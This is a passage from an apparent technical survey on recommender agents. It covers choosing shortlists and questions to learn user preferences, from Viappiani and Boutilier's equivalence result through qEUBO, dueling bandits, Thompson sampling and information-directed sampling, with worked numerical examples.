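| 187 items | 1,815 seconds | 405 seconds | 1.02 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| 506 items | 2 weeks | 2 days | 0.93 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

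Searching by EUS instead of EPU made the exact search about four to seven times faster, much less than the factor of n in the formulas. The gain is probably smaller because, with linear utilities, a program can score the whole catalogue from the average weights alone, so going through the samples takes most of the time in both searches. The two approximate methods save far more time. In the later tests from 2020, exact search took 41 seconds to find the best pair out of 506 items, while greedy selection took 0.06 seconds and query iteration took 0.01 seconds.

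Greedy selection usually gave slightly better sets than query iteration in the noiseless tests, but an agent can use both by starting query iteration from the greedy shortlist. The result is never worse than that shortlist. When the agent shortlists two of the five items, greedy selection gives x1 and x2, and query iteration changes them to x1 and x4, the best pair. When it shortlists three, greedy selection gives x1, x2 and x4, and query iteration doesn't change the list, because each item is already the best recommendation for the users who pick it. The best list of three is x1, x3 and x4, which is better by 0.001.

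## When the best shortlist and the best question differ

The theorem assumes that the user never makes a mistake, takes exactly one item, and can be shown any items in the catalogue in any order. Real users and shops break all of these assumptions. Breaking some of them doesn't change the result, but breaking others makes the best shortlist differ from the best question, often only slightly.

### Mistakes at a constant rate

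In the simplest model of mistakes, a user who sees k items picks each item that isn't her favourite with a fixed probability β, and her favourite with the remaining probability, 1 − (k − 1)β. The error rate doesn't depend on how close the items are in value to her. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that under this model the best shortlist is still the best question.

The proof again replaces each item on a list with the one the agent would recommend if the user picked it. If the agent asks about the original list and then makes its recommendation, the user gets one of the replacements with the high probability and each of the others with probability β. If the agent offers her the replacements directly, the probabilities are the same, but the high one now goes to the replacement she likes best, so she does at least as well.

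The theorem now covers sets of at most k items instead of exactly k. If there are fewer than k replacements, the agent can no longer fill the remaining places with arbitrary items, because the user may pick one by mistake.

With β = 0.1, x1 and x4 are still the best pair in the five-item example, with a value of 0.641 both as a shortlist and as a question. If the user errs more than about 16% of the time, x1 and x2 become the best pair for both purposes. When the error rate exceeds about 43%, the best set of at most two items is x2 alone, and no pair is worth asking about.

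Mistakes weaken the guarantee for greedy selection, because adding an item can lower the value of a list. A randomised version still achieves at least 1/e (about 37%) of the maximum on average.

### Mistakes between close items

A constant error rate is convenient but not very realistic. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) argues that it oversimplifies, since errors often depend on how far apart the options are in utility. Errors depend on this difference in the logistic model, and there the best shortlist and the best question can differ.

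The difference has a limit, which comes from how much a user can lose by picking the wrong item. Suppose she chooses between two items whose utilities differ by z. She picks the worse one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(γz)), so her expected loss is

z / (1 + e^(γz)).

As z increases, mistakes become rarer but more serious. The table shows three choices with γ = 3.

| Utilities of the two items | Probability of a mistake | Expected loss |
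|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| 1 and 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 0.66 and 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.089 |

To find the worst case, set the derivative of the loss to zero. This gives

(γz − 1) · e^(γz − 1) = 1/e.

The Lambert W function, written L here, solves equations of this form. L(y) is the number x for which x · eˣ = y. The loss is therefore largest when the difference is z = (1 + L(1/e))/γ, or about 1.28/γ, and the loss there is L(1/e)/γ, or about 0.2785/γ. At that difference, she picks the wrong item 22% of the time.

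For a list of k items, the worst case is one good item among k − 1 equally poor ones, and the largest expected loss is

Δ = L((k − 1)/e) / γ.

This is 0.46/γ for three items and 1.10/γ for ten. To show how small these losses are, Viappiani and Boutilier ask how often she would misjudge two items whose utilities differed by exactly Δ. For k = 2, she would misjudge them 43% of the time, close to guessing.

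The limit on a single choice also limits the conflict between the two aims.

1. By Cohn's result, no question with k answers is worth more than the best shortlist of k items would be to a user who made no mistakes.
2. A user who does make mistakes loses at most Δ when she picks from that same shortlist.
3. So the best question is worth at most Δ more than the best shortlist.

The first step holds no matter how the user makes mistakes, because a question with k answers leads to at most k different recommendations. Under any model of her choices, the conflict is at most what she would lose by choosing imperfectly from the shortlist that would be best if she made no mistakes.

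Actual losses are often well below the limit Δ. Viappiani and Boutilier calculated them for every pair among the 187 student rentals. With γ = 10, the average loss was 0.0087 and the limit was 0.0278. With γ = 30, the average was 0.0011 and the limit was 0.0093.

### The five items with noisy answers

The next table gives the best pairs in the five-item example under the logistic model.

| γ | Best shortlist | EUS | Best question | EPU | Difference | Limit (Δ) |
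|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x2 | 0.555 | x3, x4 | 0.570 | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| 2 | x1, x4 | 0.575 | x3, x4 | 0.599 | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| 3 | x1, x4 | 0.601 | x3, x4 | 0.620 | 0.019 | 0.09 |
| 5 | x1, x4 | 0.634 | x3, x4 | 0.644 | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| 10 | x1, x4 | 0.662 | x3, x4 | 0.662 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| No mistakes | x1, x4 | 0.674 | x1, x4 | 0.674 | 0 | 0 |

The conflict is largest at moderately high noise. With little noise the theorem nearly holds, and with extreme noise no question is worth much, so the choice of question matters little.

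Viappiani and Boutilier work through the case γ = 1. Items x3 and x4 make the best question because their utilities differ by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.26 for x1 and x2. The larger difference makes the user's answer more reliable, although she still chooses the wrong item 39% of the time, compared with 44% for x1 and x2. It also makes x3 and x4 a poor shortlist, because she loses more utility when she chooses wrongly. As a shortlist they are worth only 0.502, less than the 0.550 she would get from x2 alone.

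After asking her to choose between x3 and x4, the agent recommends x1 if she says x3 and x2 if she says x4. Her answer is too unreliable to justify recommending an extreme item like x3 or x4, but it is reliable enough to choose between the two moderate items, x1 and x2, which make up the best shortlist.

The conflict here is large in relative terms, because the EVOI of asking about x3 and x4 is 0.020, four times the 0.005 for x1 and x2. In absolute terms, an agent that asked about its best shortlist, x1 and x2, would lose 0.015 in EVOI.

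Mistakes can also carry information. If we already know which of two items a user prefers, we learn nothing from an error-free answer, but a user who sometimes picks the worse item probably prefers the better one only slightly. Some questions are therefore worth more with logistic errors than without them, though this is never true of the best question.

In practice, it seems enough to choose lists as if the user made no mistakes, as long as the agent allows for mistakes when it updates its belief. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations with the student rentals, greedy lists of three chosen this way led to the best rental after about five rounds with γ = 20 and about twelve with γ = 5. Optimising the noisy EUS instead gave no advantage. With 506 houses and high noise, however, greedy selection got stuck on a second-rate house in a few runs, while query iteration did well.

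*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) takes the same shortcut. Its system suggests steps a person could take to overturn an unfavourable automated decision. It assumes that users' answers follow a logistic model, but it builds its lists greedily using the EUS for error-free answers.

### Searching for a design by comparison

The same shortcut is now standard in preferential Bayesian optimisation, where a program searches a large space of designs and learns about their quality only from comparisons. A person might compare two computer animations of fire, or two walking patterns for a robotic leg brace. The belief is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that tend to give similar designs similar utilities.

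Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed choosing the pair with the highest expected utility of the better item. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extended this to lists of q items:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q))],

where f is the user's unknown utility function. This is the error-free EUS under another name, so the equivalence holds when the user makes no mistakes. With logistic mistakes, the value as a question of the list that maximises qEUBO is at most L((q − 1)/e)/γ below that of the best question a user could answer without error.

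In the five-item example with γ = 1, qEUBO would still choose x1 and x4. As a question, this pair is worth 0.560, 0.010 less than the best question but 0.005 more than the best noisy shortlist, x1 and x2.

Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO on six problems with four to seven dimensions. Three were standard mathematical test functions. The others were the design of a car cab, preferences over 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation of fire. For the animation, they collected 100 comparisons from people, fitted a model to the answers, and used it to simulate more. Each run began with random questions, and then each method chose 150 more.

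With two items per question, qEUBO had the lowest final regret on every problem except the car cab. It also beat a method that maximises information about which design is best, and took 7 to 12 seconds per question, while that method took 13 to 25. Showing four items instead of two reduced regret faster, but going from four to six gave a smaller and less consistent improvement. The tests used only simulated answers, so they don't show whether people become less reliable when comparing six animations.

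### Why qEI stalls

The closest rival in these tests was qEI, or expected improvement, which comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. It scores a list by how far its best item is expected to exceed a benchmark I, the highest expected utility among the items the agent has already asked about:

qEI(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(0, max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q)) − I)].

Early on, the best item on most lists exceeds the benchmark, and the two criteria choose similar questions. Later, qEI tends to leave out the best item found so far. If the agent already knows that item's value well, the item can't improve on itself, so including it adds nothing to qEI.

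That makes sense when each test measures a design directly, because measuring a known design again adds little information. But *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons don't measure utilities directly, so uncertainty stays high even at the items a user has compared. To find out whether a new item is better than a good known one, the agent has to compare the two.

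Astudillo and colleagues prove with four items that this can trap qEI forever. The probabilities below are one choice that meets their conditions.

| Probability | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Item 2 is the safe choice. Items 3 and 4 are either both better than item 2 or both worse. Comparing 3 with 4 has a qEI of 0.2, and comparing 2 with either of them has a qEI of 0.15, so the agent asks about 3 and 4. The answer shows which of them is better but not whether either is better than item 2. The probability that they are better than item 2 stays at 0.2 however often the agent asks this question, so it keeps recommending item 2 and its expected regret stays at 0.2.

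qEUBO assigns a value of −0.2 to comparing 3 with 4, because both are probably bad, and 0.15 to comparing 2 with 3, so it asks about 2 and 3. Under certain conditions, including a finite set of items and questions about pairs, Astudillo and colleagues prove that qEUBO's expected regret falls to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. They also tested qEI and qEUBO starting from a good, well-understood design, as a company improving an existing product would, and found that qEI stalled while qEUBO kept improving.

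Another way to learn an item's quality is to measure it directly. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) combines comparisons, which each use 1 unit of the budget, with direct tests, which each use 5. With a budget of 150 units, its method at first improved as fast as one that used only comparisons, and ended up performing about as well as methods that used only direct tests.

### Allowing for noise when choosing the question

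Since qEUBO ignores mistakes when it picks a question, it may ask about items too similar for the user to tell apart. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, show how to calculate the value of a noisy comparison exactly, given a Gaussian belief. They use the probit model, a close relative of the logistic one. Let D be the difference f(x₁) − f(x₂), and set the noise scale to 1. If the user says she prefers x₁, the expected utility of any item x becomes

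μ(x) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] · Cov(f(x), D) / √(Var(D) + 1),

where μ(x) is its expected utility beforehand, τ = E[D] / √(Var(D) + 1), and φ and Φ again belong to the standard normal. Applying this to both possible answers and weighting the best resulting recommendations by their probabilities gives the EPU.

The formula also shows why asking someone to compare two similar items barely changes any estimate. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly the same, D hardly varies, so its covariance with everything else is small and the noise term dominates the denominator.

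Wu and Gardner compared this exact rule with the two-item version of qEUBO and other methods on six test functions, with 100 questions per run. They set the noise so that simulated users erred on 10% or 30% of comparisons among the top 1% of designs. The exact rule beat nearly all the alternatives at both error rates.

In one example, once both rules had found the right region, the two-item qEUBO chose pairs of items very close together at the estimated best point, while the exact rule chose items on either side of it. qEUBO finished with slightly lower regret, 0.0182 against 0.0191. The exact rule allows for mistakes in the user's answers, but the simulated user made none in this example.

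Close pairs may be a bigger problem for programs that search one small region at a time, as those in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) do to handle many dimensions. Designs from a small region tend to have similar utilities, so the noise probably matters more.

### Questions about attributes

An agent can also ask whether the user cares more about speed or battery life. If she leaves after answering, she has no recommendation unless the agent also displayed its best single item next to the question. In the five-item example without mistakes, that item, x2, would give her 0.550, compared with 0.674 from the best pair. The shortlist would be just as good a question, so the agent gains nothing by giving up the extra 0.124.

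When users make mistakes, an attribute question may be worth the sacrifice because it can be easier to answer. If γ is again 1 and the user can say which feature matters more to her with 90% accuracy, that question has an EPU of 0.64, compared with 0.570 for the best pair and 0.555 for the best shortlist. The conflict is then 0.085, far larger than among questions about pairs. It can't exceed 0.119, because no question with two answers has an EPU above 0.674. Whether the conflict arises depends on how well people answer each kind of question, which the theory can't determine.

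Vendrov and colleagues offer a compromise in which the user compares items described by only a few attributes. These partial descriptions are easier to compare than full ones over a voice interface, for example, but they can't serve as recommendations because they aren't complete items.

In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the system shows the user a shortlist of films and asks whether they would prefer something more thought-provoking. There is no official list of thought-provoking films, so the system learns what the word means from the tags that viewers apply.

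In one of their response models, she compares her ideal film with the average of the films on display. Two lists with the same average are then equally informative, so the agent can show whichever she would rather choose from. In the earlier laptop example, the two compromises, B and C, average 0.55 on each feature, and the two extremes, A and D, average 0.525. The two pairs are therefore almost equally informative under this model, but B and C are worth 0.60 as a shortlist and A and D are worth 1.00. The agent can show her A and D and still learn about as much as it would from B and C.

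Biyik and colleagues also let the user pick a film and then say how it should differ. With two films, this gives four possible answers, so the question can be worth more than any shortlist of two. If the user makes no mistakes, it can't be worth more than the best shortlist of four. In the five-item example, the best shortlist of four is worth 0.684 and the best shortlist of two is worth 0.674, so the conflict is at most 0.010.

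### When the agent can't choose the whole list

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) studies a setting in which the user compares each new item with the previous one. The agent controls only one side of the comparison, so it can't always replace both items as the proof requires. The best shortlist and the best question can then differ even if the user never makes a mistake.

Suppose the previous item was x3. The best item to show next as a question is x5, with an EPU of 0.673. The best one to show as part of a shortlist is x4, with an EUS of 0.661, compared with 0.507 for x5. An agent that considered only the question would choose x5 for an extra 0.004 in EPU, and the user would lose 0.154 in EUS if she kept the item she picked.

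The same method lets the user say that the two items seem about equally good. A question about two items then has three possible answers, and the extra answer can lead the agent to recommend a third item. Suppose she answers "equal" whenever x1 and x4 are within 0.1 of each other, and the agent responds to that answer by recommending x2. This raises the EPU from 0.674 to 0.677. The best shortlist of three is worth 0.680, so this kind of conflict can't exceed 0.006 here.

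### Users who take several items

Someone choosing films for a weekend can pick two from a list of three. If the agent can offer ready-made pairs, the theorem still applies, because each pair counts as one item. But it doesn't apply if she picks her own pair from the list, because the pairs the agent would recommend after her different answers may contain more than three films in total, too many for the list.

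Suppose the user takes two of three items in the five-item example, never makes a mistake, and values the pair at the sum of the two utilities. The best shortlist is x1, x2 and x4, from which she gets 1.224 on average. The best question is x3, x4 and x5, after which the agent can recommend a pair worth 1.327. The difference is 0.103, or about 0.05 per item. If she had to choose her pair from x3, x4 and x5, she would get only 1.063, which is 0.161 less than she gets from the best shortlist.

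If she takes everything on the list, the conflict is complete, because the agent learns nothing from her choice, whatever it shows her. The problem is more complicated when some items go well or badly together, because a pair's value is then no longer the sum of the items' separate values.

### Order and surroundings

People often favour whatever is at the top of a list, but many models of choice ignore the order of the items. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), for example, treats a list as an unordered set.

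The theorem still holds under some habits of this kind. Suppose that with probability 0.3 the user takes the top item of two without looking further, and otherwise chooses correctly. The proof still works if each replacement keeps the position of the original, because the habit favors the top position whichever item is there. The best list is x2 followed by x1, with a value of 0.628 both as a shortlist and as a question.

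The best shortlist and the best question can differ when the habit depends on the items. In a cascade model, a user reads from the top and stops at the first item she finds acceptable. Viappiani and Boutilier leave such models to future work. Suppose that, with the five items, she takes the top item if it is worth at least 0.3 to her, and otherwise takes the better of the two. The best shortlist is x4 followed by x3, with an EUS of 0.646. The best question uses the same items in reverse order, with an EPU of 0.669. With x3 on top, she moves on to x4 only if w is above 0.6, which splits the range more usefully than the split at 0.3 when x4 comes first.

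The other items on a list can also change how a user sees each one, as when a laptop looks like a bargain next to an overpriced one. The general limit still applies, so the conflict depends on how much value she would lose to such effects on the shortlist that is best without errors. If these effects led 20% of users to choose a laptop worth 0.1 less to them than their favourite on that list, the best question could beat the best shortlist by at most 0.02.

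## When every item shown counts

Shortlists do little harm as long as the user can ignore the items she doesn't want. A listener on a radio-style music service can't ignore the songs it plays, so learning her preferences adds to the agent's regret. Whether the learning is worth that regret depends mostly on how many more songs she will hear.

### Two songs

Suppose song A is worth 0.6 to the listener for certain. Song B is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and playing it once reveals which.

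If the agent can play only one song, it should play A, because B is worth only 0.5 on average. If it can play two, it should start with B. Expected utility is then 0.1 lower in the first round, but in the second round the agent can play B again if she liked it and A if she didn't, which is worth 0.8 on average. The table gives the expected total utility.

| Rounds | A every time | B first, then the better song |
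|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Playing B has an EVOI of 0.2, and the agent gains this amount in every later round. If the agent doesn't know how long she will stay, B is still the better first song when the expected number of later rounds is above one half, which is the case if she stays after each song with a probability above one third.

A has a regret of 0.2 in every round, while B has a regret of 0.3 in the first round and zero afterwards. An agent that always plays A has the lower cumulative regret after one round, but its final regret never falls below 0.2.

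Now suppose the listener already knows both songs and may pick one. She takes B if she likes it and A otherwise, so the shortlist is worth 0.8 in the first round. No later round can do better, and the agent also learns from her pick which song she prefers. This removes the conflict, but only because she knows her own taste. If she has never heard B either, she faces the same gamble as the agent, and with one round left she should take A.

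### Why low cumulative regret slows the final choice

In this example, a single play is enough to learn the listener's preference. Real reactions are noisier, since a listener may skip a song she usually likes. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (2008) that under such noise, an agent with very low cumulative regret cannot also reduce its final regret as fast as possible.

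In their model, item i succeeds with a fixed probability each time the agent shows it and fails otherwise. After n rounds the agent recommends one item. Suppose its expected cumulative regret never exceeds C · ε(n), where ε is some function of n and the constant C may depend on the items. Then its expected final regret is at least

(Δ/2) · e^(−D · ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best item and the next best, and D is another constant that doesn't depend on n. The theorem requires at least three items, all with different success probabilities and none with a probability of 1. It also promises the bound only for some ordering of the items, because an agent that stubbornly shows the first item has no regret at all if that item happens to be the best. A survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), puts the result more compactly: final regret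 is at least e^(−C · cumulative regret).

The best methods for cumulative regret keep it to order ln n. Putting ε(n) = ln n into the bound gives (Δ/2) · n^(−D), so their final regret falls no faster than a power of n. An agent that shows every item equally often has cumulative regret that grows in proportion to n, but its final regret falls exponentially in n.

This is because an agent that avoids items that seem bad also avoids finding out that it has misjudged one. Suppose the best song pleases the listener 80% of the time. The probability that she dislikes it on each of its first m plays is 0.2^m. To keep cumulative regret near ln n over n total plays, the agent can play a song she keeps disliking only about c · ln n times, for some constant c. The probability that it is misled about the best song is then about 0.2^(c · ln n), or n^(−1.6c). An agent that divides its plays equally among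 K songs plays the best one n/K times, so the probability that she dislikes it every time is 0.2^(n/K), which shrinks exponentially with n.

Low cumulative regret still guarantees a decent final choice on average. If the agent picks its final recommendation at random from the items it has shown, weighted by how often it showed each, its expected final regret is its cumulative regret divided by n. For example, a cumulative regret of 10 after 1,000 songs means an expected final regret of 0.01.

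Bubeck and colleagues also warn that the theorem is really about very large n. They simulated 20 items and compared equal time with UCB, a standard method for low cumulative regret. UCB shows the item with the highest plausible value, which it takes to be the item's average so far plus a bonus of

√(α · ln t / number of times shown),

where t is the round and α sets how much the method explores. At moderate n, UCB had the lower final regret as well. Equal time would give each of the 20 items only ten trials in 200 rounds, while UCB soon concentrates on the few good candidates. Equal time does overtake it eventually, but by then the final regret is usually too small for a computer to represent. For a recommender that sees a user a few hundred times, then, the two kinds of regret conflict less than the theorem suggests.

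### Showing two items at a time

An agent that shows two items can use one of them to please the user and the other to learn. Researchers study this as the dueling bandit problem. In each round the agent shows a pair, and the user says which item she prefers, sometimes wrongly. Researchers define regret in two ways.

| Items shown | Weak regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|
| The best item, twice | 0 | 0 |
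| The best item and another | 0 | 1 |
| Two other items | 1 | 1 |

*Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives examples of both weak and strong regret. Weak regret suits a food delivery app that suggests restaurants, because the customer is satisfied if her favourite is among them. Strong regret suits a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking algorithms, since the user does best when both sets of results come from the better algorithm.

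Weak regret therefore suits a shortlist from which the user chooses one item, and strong regret suits the case in which every item shown counts. Both have graded versions: weak regret is the shortfall of the better item, and strong regret is the average shortfall of the two items. The next table shows the graded versions for the utilities in the five-item example.

| Items shown | Expected weak regret | Expected strong regret |
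|---|---|---|
| x1 and x4 | 0.011 | 0.177 |
| x2, twice | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The best shortlist, x1 and x4, has the lowest weak regret of any pair, but showing x2 twice has lower strong regret. Weak regret slightly overstates the agent's performance when users make mistakes, because it counts the better item on the list even if the user takes the other one.

Under weak regret, exploring adds no regret once the best item holds one of the two places. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, uses this by keeping the leading item on the screen, where each item's score is its wins minus its losses. The leader meets one challenger after another until every item has had a turn, and then a new pass begins. Its margin grows with each pass, so a few mistaken answers can't dislodge it in later passes. Suppose the user's preferences form a consistent ranking and she picks the better item of any pair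 at least 80% of the time. Then the probability that a worse item still leads against a better challenger in the fourth pass or later is at most 0.4%.

Total weak regret therefore stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. Strong regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, because every comparison with a challenger shows the user an inferior item. *Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2016) extends the fixed limit to weak regret measured in utility. Its method uses the items' features, so one comparison also gives information about similar items.

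For agents that show one item at a time, finding the best item and keeping cumulative regret low call for different strategies. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) shows that when items are shown in pairs, the same procedure can be the first step for both. It runs a series of knockout tournaments to find a likely winner. If only the final choice matters, the agent then stops. To limit weak regret, it keeps the winner on the screen and goes on testing challengers, and to limit strong regret, it shows the winner in both positions. The first two aims are compatible, since for a given margin between items, the number of comparisons needed to find the best item and the total weak regret both grow only in proportion to the size of the catalogue. Halving the margin roughly quadruples both, so they are still large when items are nearly tied.

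These results assume that one item beats every other more often than not and that preferences don't change. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) drops such assumptions and allows any pattern of outcomes. Its guarantee for K items and T rounds is of order √(K · T · log K), so even weak regret may keep growing without these assumptions.

### Thompson sampling

When the agent must show one item at a time, it needs a rule for how much recommendation quality to give up now to learn more about the user. Thompson sampling is the simplest such rule. The agent draws one possible user from its belief and shows that user's favourite item, so it shows each item with the probability it assigns to that item being the best. As the belief narrows, the draws more often lead to the same item, and exploration decreases without a preset schedule.

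With the two songs, Thompson sampling plays each with probability one half until it has tried B. On average it plays A once before trying B, so its expected total regret over a long session is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for playing B immediately. In the five-item example, its first recommendation has an expected value of 0.494. Showing x2 would give 0.550, so exploring in the first round lowers the expected value by 0.056.

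*Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* combines this kind of draw with questions. When no question has enough EVOI, its system draws a possible user from its belief and scores the films by that user's tastes.

Thompson sampling never shows an item that is certain not to be the best, even when showing it would reveal which item is. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) illustrates this with a deliberately artificial example. There are K ordinary items, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and an extra item that is never the best but whose value reveals which ordinary item is. With K = 100, showing the extra item incurs a regret of a little under 1 and identifies the best item. Thompson sampling instead tries the ordinary items one by one, with an average total regret of 49.5 before it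 finds the right one. UCB never shows the extra item either.

In a second example, the agent shows m products at once, and each product suits one of n types of customer. The best list for a known type contains only products for that type, so Thompson sampling draws a type and fills the list with products for it. With 100 types, five places and no mistakes, it may need close to 100 lists to find the right type, while lists that cover five different types need at most 20. The customer is also most likely to enjoy the varied list, as expected from the equivalence theorem. Drawing a separate type for each place on the list would avoid most of the problem.

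### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's own rule puts an explicit price on information. Let Δ(a) be the expected regret of action a in this round, and let g(a) be its information gain about which item is best. Information-directed sampling picks the action, or the random mix of actions, with the smallest value of

Δ² / g.

For a mix, Δ and g are averages over its actions. The best mix never needs more than two of them.

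Of the two songs, A has a regret of 0.2 and yields no information, and B has a regret of 0.3 and yields 1 bit. If the agent plays B with probability q, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.1q)² / q, which is smallest at q = 1. The agent therefore plays B at once, and its total regret is 0.3.

Information-directed sampling tries an uncertain option less readily when a trial gives up more reward. Suppose A is worth 0.9 instead of 0.6. Playing B now loses 0.4 in the current round and gains only 0.05 in each later one, so it takes eight later rounds to make up the loss. The ratio is smallest at q = 1/8, so on average the agent first tries B in the eighth round. In examples of this form, the average wait equals the number of later rounds needed to make up the loss, unless a single round is enough. Thompson sampling would still play B half the time. Its expected regret is therefore higher in sessions of up to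 seven rounds but lower in long ones, where it totals 0.5 compared with 0.8 for information-directed sampling. Neither rule takes account of how long the session will last.

The square in the ratio leads to a guarantee for every session length.

1. If the ratio never exceeds some number Ψ, the regret in each round is at most √(Ψ · g).
2. The total information about the best item cannot exceed H, the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which item that is.
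3. Regret over T rounds is largest when the information arrives evenly, at H/T per round. The total is therefore at most √(Ψ · H · T).

Average regret per round therefore approaches zero as T grows. The bound depends on uncertainty about the best item, which may be far smaller than uncertainty about everything the user likes. In simulations of three standard bandit problems, information-directed sampling had lower regret than both UCB and Thompson sampling. However, it is harder to compute, and Russo and Van Roy present it as a principle that has to be worked out for each application.

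Even information about which item is best is only a proxy for success in identifying it. In *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making*, Gu, Han and Qian (2025) studied a bandit in which one item beats all the others by a fixed margin. They found that an agent can have the best possible chance of identifying that item without gaining as much information as possible.

### Adding information and quality

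A designer can also give each possible list a score for information and a score for quality, and add them up with weights. Biyik and colleagues use

γ · information + (1 − γ) · quality,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the agent only wants to learn, and at γ = 0 it only wants to show good items.

The kind of information an agent values affects how well it recommends. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can show a customer its whole catalogue. Her favourite product is worth 1 to her, her second choice 1/2, her third 1/3, and so on, so the shop should always show everything and let her choose. But suppose it chooses lists by their utility plus a bonus of 0.15 per bit of information about her full ranking. With 100 products, it shows everything once and learns her favourite. For the next 19 rounds, it withholds the choices it already knows to discover the next one. She loses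 16.4 in utility, and the shop learns nothing that could improve its lists. An agent that counted only information about the best list, or used EVOI, would have kept showing everything.

With EVOI, both scores are in units of utility, and the weight depends on the number of rounds left. In the two-song example, the agent gains the EVOI of 0.2 in each later round, so EVOI should count once for each of those rounds. That means γ should be 0.5 with one later round and 0.9 with nine. One version of the knowledge gradient uses this weight, scoring each item by its expected utility plus its EVOI times the number of later rounds.

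That rule fails when a single trial can't change the decision. Suppose A is always worth 0.5, while B's success rate is 75% with probability 0.2 and 25% with probability 0.8. One success raises B's expected value only from 0.35 to 0.46, still below A's. The EVOI of one trial is therefore zero, so the agent never tries B and loses an expected 0.05 per round, indefinitely, compared with always choosing the better item. Information-directed sampling sometimes tries B, because even an inconclusive trial gives some information about which item is better.

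### What the weight changed in simulations

Biyik and colleagues tested their weighted sum on ten simulated users, with five runs each. In each run the agent asked ten questions, each showing five items from a catalogue of 1,000 made-up items. The simulated user picked one and then said whether she wanted more or less of some attribute. The researchers measured information by EVOI and varied γ from 0 to 1.

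The weight γ made only a modest difference to what the agent had learned by the end, measured by either its estimate of the user's tastes or its final list of five. It made a larger difference to the lists shown along the way, which were generally better when γ was smaller. Biyik and colleagues saw a "sweet spot" at around 0.5 and used that value afterward. They had expected that γ should fall during a session, but a constant worked well enough because the information term shrinks by itself as the agent learns.

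This suggests that an agent can show much better items during the interview while making its final recommendation only slightly worse. The evidence for 0.5 in particular is weak, because that value comes from one artificial catalogue and depends on the scales of the two scores. Quality here is the sum of the expected utilities of all five items, while EVOI concerns a single future recommendation.

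Summing over all the items is right if the user has to experience every one. If she picks one and ignores the rest, summing favours lists of similar, safe items. In the five-item example, the weighted sum chooses x1 and x2 for any γ below about 0.97. If quality meant the expected utility of the item she picks, x1 and x4 would be best on both scores and the weight would make no difference. As Biyik and colleagues acknowledge, the tension they study disappears for plain choices from a list under several natural models of the user. It arises in their setting because they also ask about attributes.

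They also ran a larger simulation, with 10,000 items, in which EVOI led to better recommendations than either of two entropy-based criteria. Asking users to pick an item and then comment on an attribute worked best, followed by asking them only to pick an item. Questions about attributes alone did about as well at first but soon stopped helping, since only five attributes had names. With real film ratings and simulated answers, the combined question improved the ranking of recommended films by 10–20% compared with asking only for a pick.

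In the larger simulation, the agent's rankings were 10–15% better when it searched for the items and the attribute together than when it built the list by Thompson sampling or one item at a time. Random lists also did surprisingly well, probably because they are varied. Allowing for uncertainty about how the system represents a word such as "funny" brought a gain of similar size. None of these experiments involved real users.

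In *A penny for your thoughts?*, Passos, Van Gael and colleagues tried the idea on people. Their recommender adds the expected ratings of the films it shows now to a discounted estimate of the ratings that the user's feedback will make possible later. In a simulation with 20 rounds of ten films, it averaged 4.69 to 4.71 stars, while a greedy recommender averaged 4.59. Changing the weight on future ratings by a factor of 200 changed the average by only 0.02 stars.

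Passos and colleagues then surveyed 67 friends and colleagues, each of whom saw ten rounds of five films. Those who got the new recommender wanted to see 39.2% of the films that were new to them, compared with 35.4% in the greedy group. They had liked 83.9% of the films they already knew, compared with 82.3% in the greedy group. The researchers report that both differences are statistically significant, with margins of error of at most 0.6 percentage points. But 67 people rating 50 films each produce only 3,350 ratings, which would normally leave margins of about two points or more. The results are encouraging, but chance could explain a good part of the differences.

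### Asking while recommending

An agent can sometimes ask about items instead of trying them out and showing some poor ones. In the two-song example, a question that settled whether the listener likes B's genre, and therefore B, would raise the value of the first song from 0.6 to 0.8.

*Conversational Contextual Bandit* (2019) formalized this problem. The agent recommends one item per round and may also ask about key terms, such as a category of news articles. Each answer helps it predict the user's reaction to every item the term covers. The paper proves a smaller upper bound on regret for its method, ConUCB, than for the same approach without questions.

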